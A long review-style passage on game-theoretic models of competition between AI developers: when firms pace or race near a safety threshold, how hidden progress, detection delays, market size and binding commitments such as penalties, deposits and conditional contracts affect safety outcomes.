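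In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate r is 3. Suppose both firms start on the threshold and pace permanently. Each firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate of 1, and its rival's progress reduces that to 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the discount rate leaves 2.5, so pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400 times each firm's starting rate of profit.

If both race, profit grows at a rate of 1, but disaster may cut it off. The hazard in this example is about 6.4 times the frontier's distance above the threshold, so it starts at zero and passes 0.9 after about 0.28 time units of racing. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this changing risk with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. Here it is 0.9, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

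Both firms would rather pace than race. Whether they can do so depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example, which is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth more than pacing, and either firm can secure the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival cannot develop faster than a racing firm, so it cannot add to the danger, and if it goes slower, the racing firm's profit rises.

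The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example. It equals the extra growth a leading firm gets by racing instead of pacing when its rival races regardless. A leader gives up more by slowing down alone than together with its rival, because in a joint slowdown each firm gains from the other's slower progress. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so the gap grows with the damage that one firm's progress does to the other.

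### Three regimes

Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for Markov perfect equilibria, which are subgame-perfect equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the current state and not on how the firms reached it. The state here is the two firms' capabilities and the threshold. A firm can therefore respond to its rival's lead but cannot punish the rival merely for breaking a promise.

The analysis compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed in every state. In the pacing profile, if the firms are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then pace. If they are level and slightly above it, they pause until the threshold catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. If one firm has fallen behind, it races to catch up, and the leader does whatever is best for itself given that the follower will race.

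| Effective hazard | In the example | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | The firms cannot pace for ever from a tie on the threshold |
| Between the cutoffs, or equal to one of them | 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

With an effective hazard of 0.9, the example falls in the middle row.

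Pacing holds there because neither firm can get ahead of the other. If one firm speeds up from a tie, the other races as soon as it is behind, and since both have the same top speed, no gap opens. The first firm has only raised both firms' capabilities and exposed itself to disaster. Its best options are then to keep racing forever, which is worth 0.345 from the threshold, or to pause and return to pacing. Neither is worth more than the 0.400 it already had from pacing.

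### Why one firm cannot slow the race alone

In the racing equilibrium, each firm gets a payoff of 0.345. Both could get 0.400, but neither can improve its payoff alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, one firm is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces and the rival races, the rival closes the gap in 0.2 time units.

Suppose the rival keeps racing after that. The leader has avoided danger for 0.2 time units but has lost its lead, and from then on it has to race too. This is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the outset, so the leader races from the outset.

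The same slowdown would be worth about 0.370 if the rival would start pacing once it had drawn level. The leader would give up the same lead over the same 0.2 time units but would gain lasting safety. Slowing down is worthwhile for the leader only if the rival responds to it, which the rival doesn't do in the racing equilibrium.

The follower has no reason to hold back either. It is below the frontier, so its progress does not add to the danger, and slowing down would only make the leader less willing to wait.

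When the hazard is high enough, the leader does better to stay safe for a while, even though its rival never will. At an effective hazard of 1.2, racing from the outset is worth 0.313 to the leader, while pacing until the rival draws level and then racing is worth 0.322. The racing profile therefore stops being an equilibrium above the upper cutoff.

### Firms that have already gone too far

The pacing equilibrium does not bring the firms back to safety from every starting point. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold. Two level firms that are 0.05 above it get 0.354 by pausing until the threshold catches up and then pacing, more than the 0.345 they would get by racing. If they are 0.1 above it, pausing is worth only 0.322, because they spend longer at risk with no growth in profit. In the pacing equilibrium, they then race for ever. The firms switch from pausing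 to racing at about 0.062 above the threshold, a distance the threshold covers in about an eighth of a time unit.

Two firms might therefore keep a promise to stop at the threshold but, with the same payoffs, break a promise to return to it after going far past it. Even when pausing is worthwhile, the leading firm may delay it. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader already above the threshold does best to race a little further before waiting for its rival.

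### What makes restraint easier

A faster rise in the threshold, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. With a constant hazard, faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, they fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.9 now rules out the racing profile.

However, faster safety progress cannot always rule out racing when the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold. The closer g is to 1, the more slowly two racing firms move away from the threshold, so they gain less from racing but also face less danger. Fudenberg and Koh show that some racing equilibria survive no matter how close g is to 1. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, racing remains an equilibrium at any g if the hazard is no more than 4 times the distance.

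The two cutoffs depend on the discount rate only if the hazard rises with distance. A patient firm then gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

Danger makes the firms behave better only because it threatens their own profits, which is the only harm the model includes. At a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 and pacing 0.400, so both firms race. Disaster then has a one-in-three chance of striking within one time unit and is certain to strike eventually. The firms accept this because they give little weight to the profits they will lose.

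### Strategies that remember a breach

Firms may also respond to their rival's past actions, as in the repeated game. Fudenberg and Koh therefore ask what can happen in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, including those in which a firm responds to a past breach.

If racing is worth more than pacing, remembering past moves does not help the firms restrain themselves. A firm can always secure the racing payoff, so no threat can make it pace for ever. Theorem 2 shows that both firms will race for ever from a tie on the threshold if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the example that fraction is 5. With r at 3, the theorem does not apply, because the effective hazard would have to be both above 2 and below the lower cutoff of 0.5. The theorem does apply with r at 5 and an effective hazard of 0.4, so both firms will race for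 ever from the tie.

If racing is worth no more than pacing, a grim trigger with permanent racing as the punishment can keep the firms on the threshold. Proposition 3 extends this result to a much wider class of profit functions, which may differ between the firms. Each firm's profit must grow by at least a proportion α for each unit of its own capability and must not rise with its rival's capability. The hazard must never exceed (1 − g)α. Under these conditions, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm prefers it to mutual racing at every point along the path as the technology advances.

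The ceiling on the hazard makes the threat credible, because it ensures that a firm prefers to race once its rival is racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 in the example, a firm that lets itself fall one unit of capability short of racing cuts its later profits by a factor of e². The risk it avoids raises its chance of surviving to earn them by a factor of at most e^1.8. It loses on balance, so it races. (The rising hazard in the original example has no ceiling, so Proposition 3 does not cover it, but the pacing profile is an equilibrium there anyway.)

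The pacing profile is also more forgiving than a grim trigger. If two firms following it together drift slightly above the threshold, they pause and then resume pacing. Their agreement therefore does not depend on a punishment that both would later want to call off.

Theorem 2 also puts an upper limit on the probability of a disaster by any given date, if r exceeds α and g exceeds one half. A firm can always race, but it can also pause, which leaves its rival the safe course of letting the threshold catch up and then pacing. Since a disaster would ruin both firms, whatever the rival does to protect its own profits also protects the pausing firm. Pausing can therefore guarantee a firm a higher payoff than racing, and its rival can take this into account when it considers pausing itself, and so on. Every equilibrium must give each firm at least its guaranteed payoff, which rules out paths with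 too much early risk. But if pausing guarantees a firm no more than racing does, the limit is no lower than the probability of disaster in an all-out race.

Firms may agree to do something unsafe. Proposition 2 shows that very patient firms can sometimes do better by taking turns to race than by pacing. Suppose r is 1.2 and the hazard is a constant 0.6, with the other numbers unchanged. Pacing is worth 1.43 to each firm, but each can get more than 5 if they keep alternating, with one racing while the other waits, and punish any break in the pattern with permanent racing. The first turn immediately takes the frontier above the threshold, so this cooperation does not benefit people who wanted the firms to stay below it.

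### Capability that a rival cannot see

The model so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. AI developers often have internal systems that are more capable than anything they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a version with a lag L between development and deployment. A new system earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. With the lag, pacing means that each system is exactly at the threshold when the firm releases it.

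A firm that starts racing in secret has L time units before its rival finds out. The rival then races too as punishment, but it cannot go faster than the firm that cheated, so it never closes the gap of (1 − g)L.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 in the example, the calculation is short. While the rival is still pacing, the cheating firm's expected discounted profit falls at a rate of 2.4, made up of 3 for discounting, 0.9 for the hazard and 0.5 for the rival's progress, less 2 for its own progress. Once the rival races, the rate is 2.9. Racing in secret is therefore worth

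B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

With a lag of 0.3, cheating gives the firm 0.382, so it does better by pacing, which gives 0.400. With a lag of 1, cheating gives 0.410, so the firm cheats. The two options are equally good at a lag of about 0.61, and pacing fails if the lag is any longer.

The same formula gives the longest lag at other hazards.

| Constant hazard | Value of racing when both race | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
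| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.417 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | Any |

These figures cannot be converted into months or years, because the example is not an estimate of any real industry. At a discount rate of 3, profit that arrives one time unit later loses 95% of its value, so for most firms a unit would have to be much longer than a year.

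At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm prefers to pace however long the lag, even if its rival would never respond to a breach. But both firms racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag and hazard, so they may still fail to pace. When both start level and one is certain to race, the other would earn less by slowing down and would not reduce the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems. In the example, shortening the lag from 1 to 0.3 would make pacing possible without changing the firms' payoffs.

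Fudenberg and Koh assume that a system poses no danger until the firm deploys it to earn money. That is doubtful for AI systems that developers already use internally, whose risks METR assessed in a report they cite. If systems were dangerous before deployment, a firm that raced in secret would risk its current profits as well as its later ones, so it would have less to gain.

### When faster detection backfires

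*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing but never restart. The danger comes from further development, so it ends once both have stopped. Each firm learns of the other's stop only after a random delay. When the risk is high, both want the race to end, but each would rather be the second to stop.

In their example, with a hazard of 1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and r at 0.1, the critical average delay in news is 15 time units. If the average delay is longer, racing for ever is an equilibrium, and disaster is certain in it. If the delay is shorter, both firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium, although they may keep racing for a while first.

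Shorter delays can do harm if the firms also doubt each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it to race whatever happens. Even this small chance can be enough for a rational firm to stop, because stopping together is worth 10 in the example and racing for ever about 1.2. With an average delay of 3 time units, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately. No such equilibrium exists when the average delay is 1, and both firms race until disaster strikes. The shorter delay makes the loss from waiting to confirm that the rival has stopped so small that neither firm will stop without confirmation.

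If the delay shrinks further, to half a time unit, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again, because a firm that stops first can now expect a rational rival to notice and follow quickly. But the improvement may be small, since the probability that two rational firms never stop could still be as high as about 90%. A moderately fast monitoring scheme could therefore leave distrustful firms worse off than a slow one would.

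### Where a pledge might matter

Neither paper models a pledge. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms make no promises, and whether they pace depends on the capabilities they can see and on what each expects the other to do next. When racing and pacing are both equilibria, a public pledge to pace could lead each firm to expect the other to pace, though this is an interpretation and not one of the paper's results.

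If a non-binding pledge could do this, it would raise each firm's payoff in the example from 0.345 to 0.400, a gain of 0.055. It would work like talk in a stag hunt, where each player wants to keep its word as long as the other does. Below the lower cutoff, the pledge would achieve nothing because each firm could secure more by racing.

Aumann objected that a firm planning to break such a pledge would make the same promise as an honest one. The objection is weaker if the firms start level and can see each other's progress immediately. A firm that intends to race then gains nothing by lying, because a rival that believed the promise would start racing as soon as it fell behind. The firm gets 0.345 whether or not it is believed. If progress is seen only after a lag of 0.3, and the hazard is constant at 0.9, the firm gets 0.382 if its rival believes the promise and 0.345 if the rival races from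 the start. Hidden progress therefore makes a breach more profitable and the pledge less informative.

A pledge to pace also requires the firms to agree on where the threshold is. In the model, both firms know where it is, how fast it moves and the hazard above it. Real developers could disagree about all three, and each could claim to be pacing while its rival saw a breach.

### Other firms, costs and victims

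The model has only two firms, so it does not cover what happens when a third developer enters or refuses to slow down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how market structure affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

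UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms decide once and for all how to balance speed and safety. In that model, a company that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium, slowing down has no such effect, because the rival races in every state.

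Development also has no direct cost in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so a firm saves no money by pausing. If racing required more computers and staff than pacing, slowing down would be more attractive because it would avoid some of that spending. Money already spent matters only through the capability it bought, which keeps earning profits during a pause.

The model assumes that a disaster harms only the two firms, which lose their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain, and would race under fewer conditions, if they took losses to society into account. Without a liability rule or some other reason to count those losses, both firms can prefer a race that is far too dangerous for everyone else.

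## What does one firm's restraint achieve if its rivals stay free?

In Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium, a firm that slows down loses its lead while its rival keeps racing. In other models, one firm's restraint has more effect, but how much depends heavily on how many rivals stay free.

### Racing to move first

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms that each decide when to adopt a new technology. Waiting makes adoption cheaper, but the first firm to adopt earns more until its rival follows. Each firm therefore has a reason to adopt just before the other.

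*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) illustrates this with two firms. A firm earns 440 a period while it is the only adopter and 300 once both have adopted. The discount rate is 10%, and the cost of adopting starts at 20,000 and falls at a rate of 24% a period. If one firm could reserve the right to go first, it would adopt after 11.4 periods and the other would follow after 13.0. In present value, the leader would earn 611 and the follower 577.

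The follower would therefore rather adopt just before 11.4 and lead. Its rival would then want to adopt earlier still. This undercutting pulls the first adoption forward to about 10.1 periods, when adopting is so expensive that leading is worth only 577, the same as following. One firm adopts then, and the other still waits until 13.0.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if a firm gains little by adopting before its rival, two firms can both wait and adopt together at a late date that suits them best. This cannot happen in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's version, because they assume that a firm's earnings before it adopts do not depend on whether its rival has adopted.

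### Announced release dates

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies preemption to AI. Two firms each develop a system that becomes better and safer with time. The first to release gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%, or they split it equally if they release together. With Qi's main numbers, a firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, when its system is at 91% of its maximum quality. Competition moves the first release forward to time 0.38, when quality is only 32% of the maximum.

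Qi then lets each firm promise not to release before a date it announces. If the announcements are cheap talk, the firms ignore them and the first release still comes at 0.38. If they are "credible", both firms can wait until 2.40. But the model makes the dates credible by making earlier release impossible, so this result applies to binding commitments and doesn't support non-binding pledges.

The formulas in Qi's model give these payoffs:

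| What happens | One firm | The other firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both release at 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| One releases at 0.38, the other at 2.40 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Both release at 2.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One releases just before 2.40, the other at 2.40 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Qi is wrong that both firms release at time 0.38 in equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to release at time 0.38 gets 0.15 by matching it and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, so it waits. This agrees with Fudenberg and Tirole's result, in which the two firms earn the same but move at different times.

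Qi also cites the new models that four AI companies released in November 2025 as confirmation that firms release simultaneously. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler offer another explanation for such clusters, though it applies only with at least three firms. If adopting second is much better than adopting third, firms compete hard to be second, and the second adoption comes early. A firm that wanted to be alone in the market would have to adopt even earlier. If that costs more than a short monopoly is worth, the first two firms adopt together.

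### A binding commitment by one firm

Qi's formulas also cover a commitment by only one firm, though Qi does not examine that case. Suppose a contract prevents firm A from releasing before 2.40, while firm B stays free. B no longer has to fear preemption, so it keeps improving its system until just before 2.40, releases it and gets 0.50. A's commitment delays the first release from 0.38 to almost 2.40, and A still gets 0.21, the same as in the race.

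A pledge would not achieve this. If B waited, A would want to break its word and release just before B did. B would expect this, so the race would resume.

B would also rather stay free, because it would get only 0.36 if it bound itself too. Two firms that chose their commitments independently would therefore not both choose 2.40, although Qi says they could. Each would need a commitment that applied only if the other made one.

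A third firm removes the benefit of A's restraint. In Qi's three-firm version, the first to release gets 70% of the market and the others get 15% each. If A binds itself to 2.40, firms B and C still race each other, and the first release comes at about 0.17 with or without A's commitment.

### What a month's delay costs a lab

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three AI labs, any of which could cause a catastrophe. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its systems more capable and serving customers.

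Slower development gives a lab more time to learn how to make powerful systems safe, but it also prolongs the lab's exposure to the dangers of the systems it already has. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business worth, say, 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. A lab that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win the prize.

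Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole race. If every lab has to slow down together, one of them still wins the prize, and a month's delay lowers the labs' expected payoff by only 0.25% through discounting. They gain from the delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points.

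A lab that finishes a month later than its rivals also loses 0.25% through discounting, plus another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. Slowing down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three labs would remove together, so the lab accepts the delay only if a joint delay would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points. Gan divides this threshold into three parts.

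| Part of the hurdle | Percentage points a month |
| --- | --- |
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Hazard borne by the other labs | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 |

### Racing and a common rule

Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets every lab's research share at the same level, chosen to maximize their joint payoff. That payoff, like each lab's own, excludes harm to everyone else.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
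| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs compete without a prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures for racing are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and both reflect the group's judgement. Gan then assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the advantage of finishing early so that they would choose to. The 7.5 points are the amount the contest must contribute for labs to race at the assumed speed.

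The other rows depend heavily on how well safety research works. Nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the hazard, as Gan acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

How much the contest matters also depends on how Gan measures it. Removing the contest, so that the prize no longer rewards speed, closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule if nothing else changes. If the labs already count all the danger their own research creates, removing the contest closes only another 39% of the original gap.

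If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%, and the hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 points. Below a risk of about 12%, the assumed speed can be explained without a contest, since discounting and the danger that each lab ignores would be enough to push labs beyond it.

### One restrained lab among three

Gan next holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two choose their own. A rule holding all three to that share would reduce the risk much more.

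| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Catastrophe probability with one restrained lab | Catastrophe probability if all three adopt that share | Part of the common rule's benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Most of this drop comes from the restrained lab's own systems being safer. By Gan's formulas, the risk would still fall to about 61% if the rivals stayed at 50%.

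The restrained lab finishes after 69 months and its rivals after about 20, so its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. A more moderate cut in the research share, to 10%, would lower the lab's expected payoff by only about 2% and still reduce the risk to 68%.

A pledge by all three labs to follow the common rule would not hold, because a lab that raised its own share from 0.06% to 5% while the other two kept the pledge would increase its expected payoff by about 70%. Gan also concludes that the voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026 would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

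In Gan's model, if all three labs published their capability research immediately, they would choose the common rule's pace without any commitment. No lab could then get ahead, and each would speed up or slow down all three equally. But a lab that delayed publication or kept some work private would gain a head start, and the incentive to race would return.

### When rivals slow down or speed up

When one lab holds back, its rivals have a better chance of winning the prize. They therefore have more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But they also have a reason to speed up, because with one lab falling behind, the contest comes closer to a race between the remaining labs, and an extra month's lead can change their chances more.

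When one of N equally fast labs slows down slightly, Gan finds that the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each lab keeps. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the one rival always slows down. With three labs, the prize has to be worth more than 3 times the business, and with four, more than 8 times.

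Gan's main example has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times the business. A small change by one lab therefore has almost no effect on its rivals, although they slow down in response to the larger cuts in the table.

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so these responses are not reactions during the race. The results are Nash equilibria in fixed shares, not subgame-perfect equilibria of a race in which labs can change course. So a lab that is four years ahead cannot slow down to make the last steps safer, and labs cannot punish a rival for breaking a pledge.

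*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues) found that even a tiny head start can sometimes keep rivals out of a patent race, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. If leapfrogging is impossible, a lab that slowed down might end the contest instead of leaving its rivals in a long race.

Gan's model also leaves out the money that labs earn from customers during the race. A restrained lab would have more computing power to serve those customers, so it may lose less from restraint than the model implies.

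### Two teams and three teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model is static, so all teams choose once, at the same time.

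In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and every level from 0 to µ is equally likely. Each of the n teams then chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0 if they don't mind who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the probability of disaster is 50%, rising to 67% with three teams.

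Information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. A team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider restraint by one team, but its effect can be worked out from their assumptions. Suppose again that µ and e are 1 and nobody knows any team's capability. If one of two teams visibly binds itself to full safety, the other raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.82, because it now wins two times in three and so has more to lose from a disaster. The probability of disaster falls from 50% to 12%.

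The cautious team also gains, as its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 25% to 33%. But with its rival's safety level at 0.82, it could raise that chance to 43% by lowering its own safety level to about 0.7, so a pledge would not be enough to prevent this.

With three teams, one team's full safety achieves much less. The other two still race each other and raise their safety levels only from 0.33 to 0.48. The probability of disaster falls from 67% to 50%, a quarter of the reduction that full safety by all three would achieve. That share is close to Gan's 27%, although the two models have little in common. Restraint also cuts the cautious team's chance of winning to less than 4%.

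### Firms that divide their resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. But if one firm convincingly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too. All the firms can end up better off, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work.

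Their model also explains why a firm might stay in a race it expects to be harmful. As Dziuda points out, a catastrophe would affect the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Withdrawing would protect it only if doing so made its rivals' work safer. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this pressure may lead firms to support regulation, since a rule for the whole industry would let each spend more on safety without falling behind.

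## Which binding mechanisms change the outcome, and how strong must they be?

In the two-firm game, B breaks its pledge because releasing alone earns it 9 and holding earns it 6. A penalty can make holding more profitable. Suppose both firms have invested and each must pay a penalty F if it releases its product.

### How large the penalty has to be

If A has held, B holds if F is above 3, which could happen if B would lose that much in staff and customers by releasing. If A has released, B gets 2 by holding and 4 − F by releasing, so it holds if F is above 2. A penalty between 2 and 3 therefore stops B from releasing if A has released, but not if A has held.

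| Penalty | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2 | Releases | Releases | 4 − F | 4 − F |
| Between 2 and 3 | Releases | Holds | 9 − F | 2 |
| Above 3 | Holds | Holds | 6 | 6 |

If the penalty is below 2, both firms still release and pay it. Between 2 and 3, the penalty helps A, the firm that moves first. A releases because it knows B will not follow, and B ends up with less than the 4 it would have had without a penalty. Above 3, both firms hold and neither pays anything.

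A weak penalty can also keep B out of the market. Suppose investing costs 3 and the penalty is 2.5. B would spend 3 to earn 2, so it does not invest, and A nets 7 as the only firm. A would net 1 with no penalty and 3 with a penalty strong enough to make both firms keep their commitments. An established firm may therefore favour a penalty too weak to enforce the commitments.

If the firm that releases pays its rival rather than the state, the thresholds stay at 2 and 3. But with a payment of 2.5, B now gets 4.5 when A releases, so entering is worthwhile for B. The drawback, which Schelling noted for promises between two parties, is that the rival can waive the payment and outsiders have no say.

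Setting the penalty as a share of the releaser's earnings avoids the awkward middle range. At 40%, releasing alone is worth 5.4 and releasing together 2.4. B then holds if A holds but still releases if A releases, so A holds too. Any share above one third is enough.

These figures assume that the enforcer catches every breach. If it catches one in four, a firm that cares only about its average payoff expects to pay F/4, so F has to exceed 12. If the enforcer also fines one innocent firm in twenty, F has to exceed 15, because a firm that holds can still be fined.

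A fine of 12 is more than the 9 that a lone releaser earns. If the firm has no other assets, it can lose at most 9, so its expected loss is at most 2.25. No fine will deter it unless the enforcer catches more than one breach in three.

Sunk investment also raises the required penalty, so one that was adequate when the firms signed the agreement may be far too small once they have built extra capacity. Suppose that capacity raises the value of releasing alone to 12. A penalty that is certain to be imposed then has to exceed 6, and one that the enforcer imposes one time in four has to exceed 24. The range in which A releases and B holds widens from 2–3 to 2–6.

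### Which firm the contract should bind

If a contract binds only one firm, A or B, to hold whatever happens, the other releases and takes 9, leaving the bound firm with 2. The bound firm would have done better without a contract.

The result changes if B makes a matching commitment, a binding promise to hold if and only if A holds. A can then rely on B to follow, so A holds voluntarily. Both firms get 6 instead of 4, even though only B is under an obligation.

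The contract needs to penalize B only for releasing after A has held, because B would retaliate against a breach by A anyway. The penalty must exceed 3. A smaller one would not change the outcome, but it would do no harm, because B could still retaliate.

A matching commitment by one firm is enough only if A moves first, B sees what A does, and A cannot release later. If the firms choose at the same time, or if A can change its mind after B has held, both firms have to bind themselves.

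If B writes its own commitment, however, it may promise less than full matching. Suppose B promises that if A holds, a public lottery will decide whether B does too, with a 60% chance that it must. A then gets 4.4 on average by holding and 4 by releasing, so it still holds. B averages 7.2, compared with 6 under full matching. The promise is binding and both firms gain from it, but B has a 40% chance of being free to release the product that the pledge was meant to keep off the market.

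### Deposits and hostages

A deposit avoids the problem of collecting a penalty from a firm that cannot pay. Each firm places more than 3 with an escrow agent, who returns the money only if the firm holds. The agent only has to observe whether the firm released its product, but both firms have to trust the agent to follow the rules. A non-refundable fee would not work because it would be a sunk cost.

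If the agent detects only one breach in four, the deposit has to exceed 12. At a 10% cost of capital, locking up 12 without interest costs a firm 1.2 a year. Mutual restraint is worth only 2 more to each firm than mutual release, so this cost would use up the whole gain in twenty months. The firms themselves would therefore benefit from better detection, because they could post a smaller deposit.

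The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1983 that firms can support an exchange by giving each other "hostages", such as specialized assets that lose their value if the relationship ends. The firms can enforce this arrangement without a court, as long as each can tell when the other has broken its word. For example, two competitors that relied on each other for an important component would both have something to lose from a breach.

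A good hostage is worth a lot to the firm that gives it and little to the firm that holds it, so the holder is less tempted to keep it. Cash is valuable to both firms, so if B's forfeited deposit goes to A, A gains by accusing B of a breach. It is safer to send the money to someone who has no part in judging whether a breach occurred.

Small differences in the rules can determine whether a binding commitment changes the outcome. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) compares two escrow schemes that hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. In one, a seller who can commit itself through a self-executing program can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that actually arrived, and the buyer loses its deposit. The other scheme is not open to this attack.

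### Plans that are expensive to change

Some commitments need no enforcer because changing plans is expensive. In 2008 Guillermo Caruana and Liran Einav modelled players who can revise their plans until a deadline, at a cost that rises as the deadline approaches. For example, a firm that has hired staff and ordered equipment for one schedule cannot cheaply switch to another. For such a commitment to work, other players must be able to see the plans and know that changing them is expensive.

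Rising costs of this kind would not sustain restraint in the two-firm game. Suppose both firms plan to hold, and the cost of switching to release rises smoothly from zero to well above 3. Once the cost passes 2, a firm will no longer switch in response to its rival, because doing so gains it only 2. But a firm still gains by switching first until the cost reaches 3. Each firm can anticipate this, so the plans to hold fail before the deadline.

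The plans would survive if a firm that held alone got 0 instead of 2. It would then gain 4 by answering a switch, so both firms would still be ready to answer at any cost low enough to tempt either to switch.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

If two firms each commit to match whatever the other does, their promises don't determine the outcome, because both holding and both releasing are consistent with them. Other pairs of conditional promises can't both be kept, and *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50.

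They solve this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the other player's action. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types, so every pair of choices leads to one definite result.

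With the payoffs of the two-firm game, each firm gets 6 if both hire flexible lawyers. A firm that instead hires a tough lawyer, or has no lawyer and releases, gets 4, because the other firm's flexible lawyer responds by releasing. Hiring a flexible lawyer pays at least as much as the alternatives, whatever the other firm does. This works even though the firms meet only once, but they must observe the instructions each has given. The arrangement holds because neither firm can recall its lawyer.

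Kalai and colleagues prove that suitable commitments of this kind can support any feasible pair of average payoffs in a two-player game, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. Each player can always choose to play the original game without committing. The set of payoffs is the same as in the folk theorem for repeated games, but the players don't need to play more than once.

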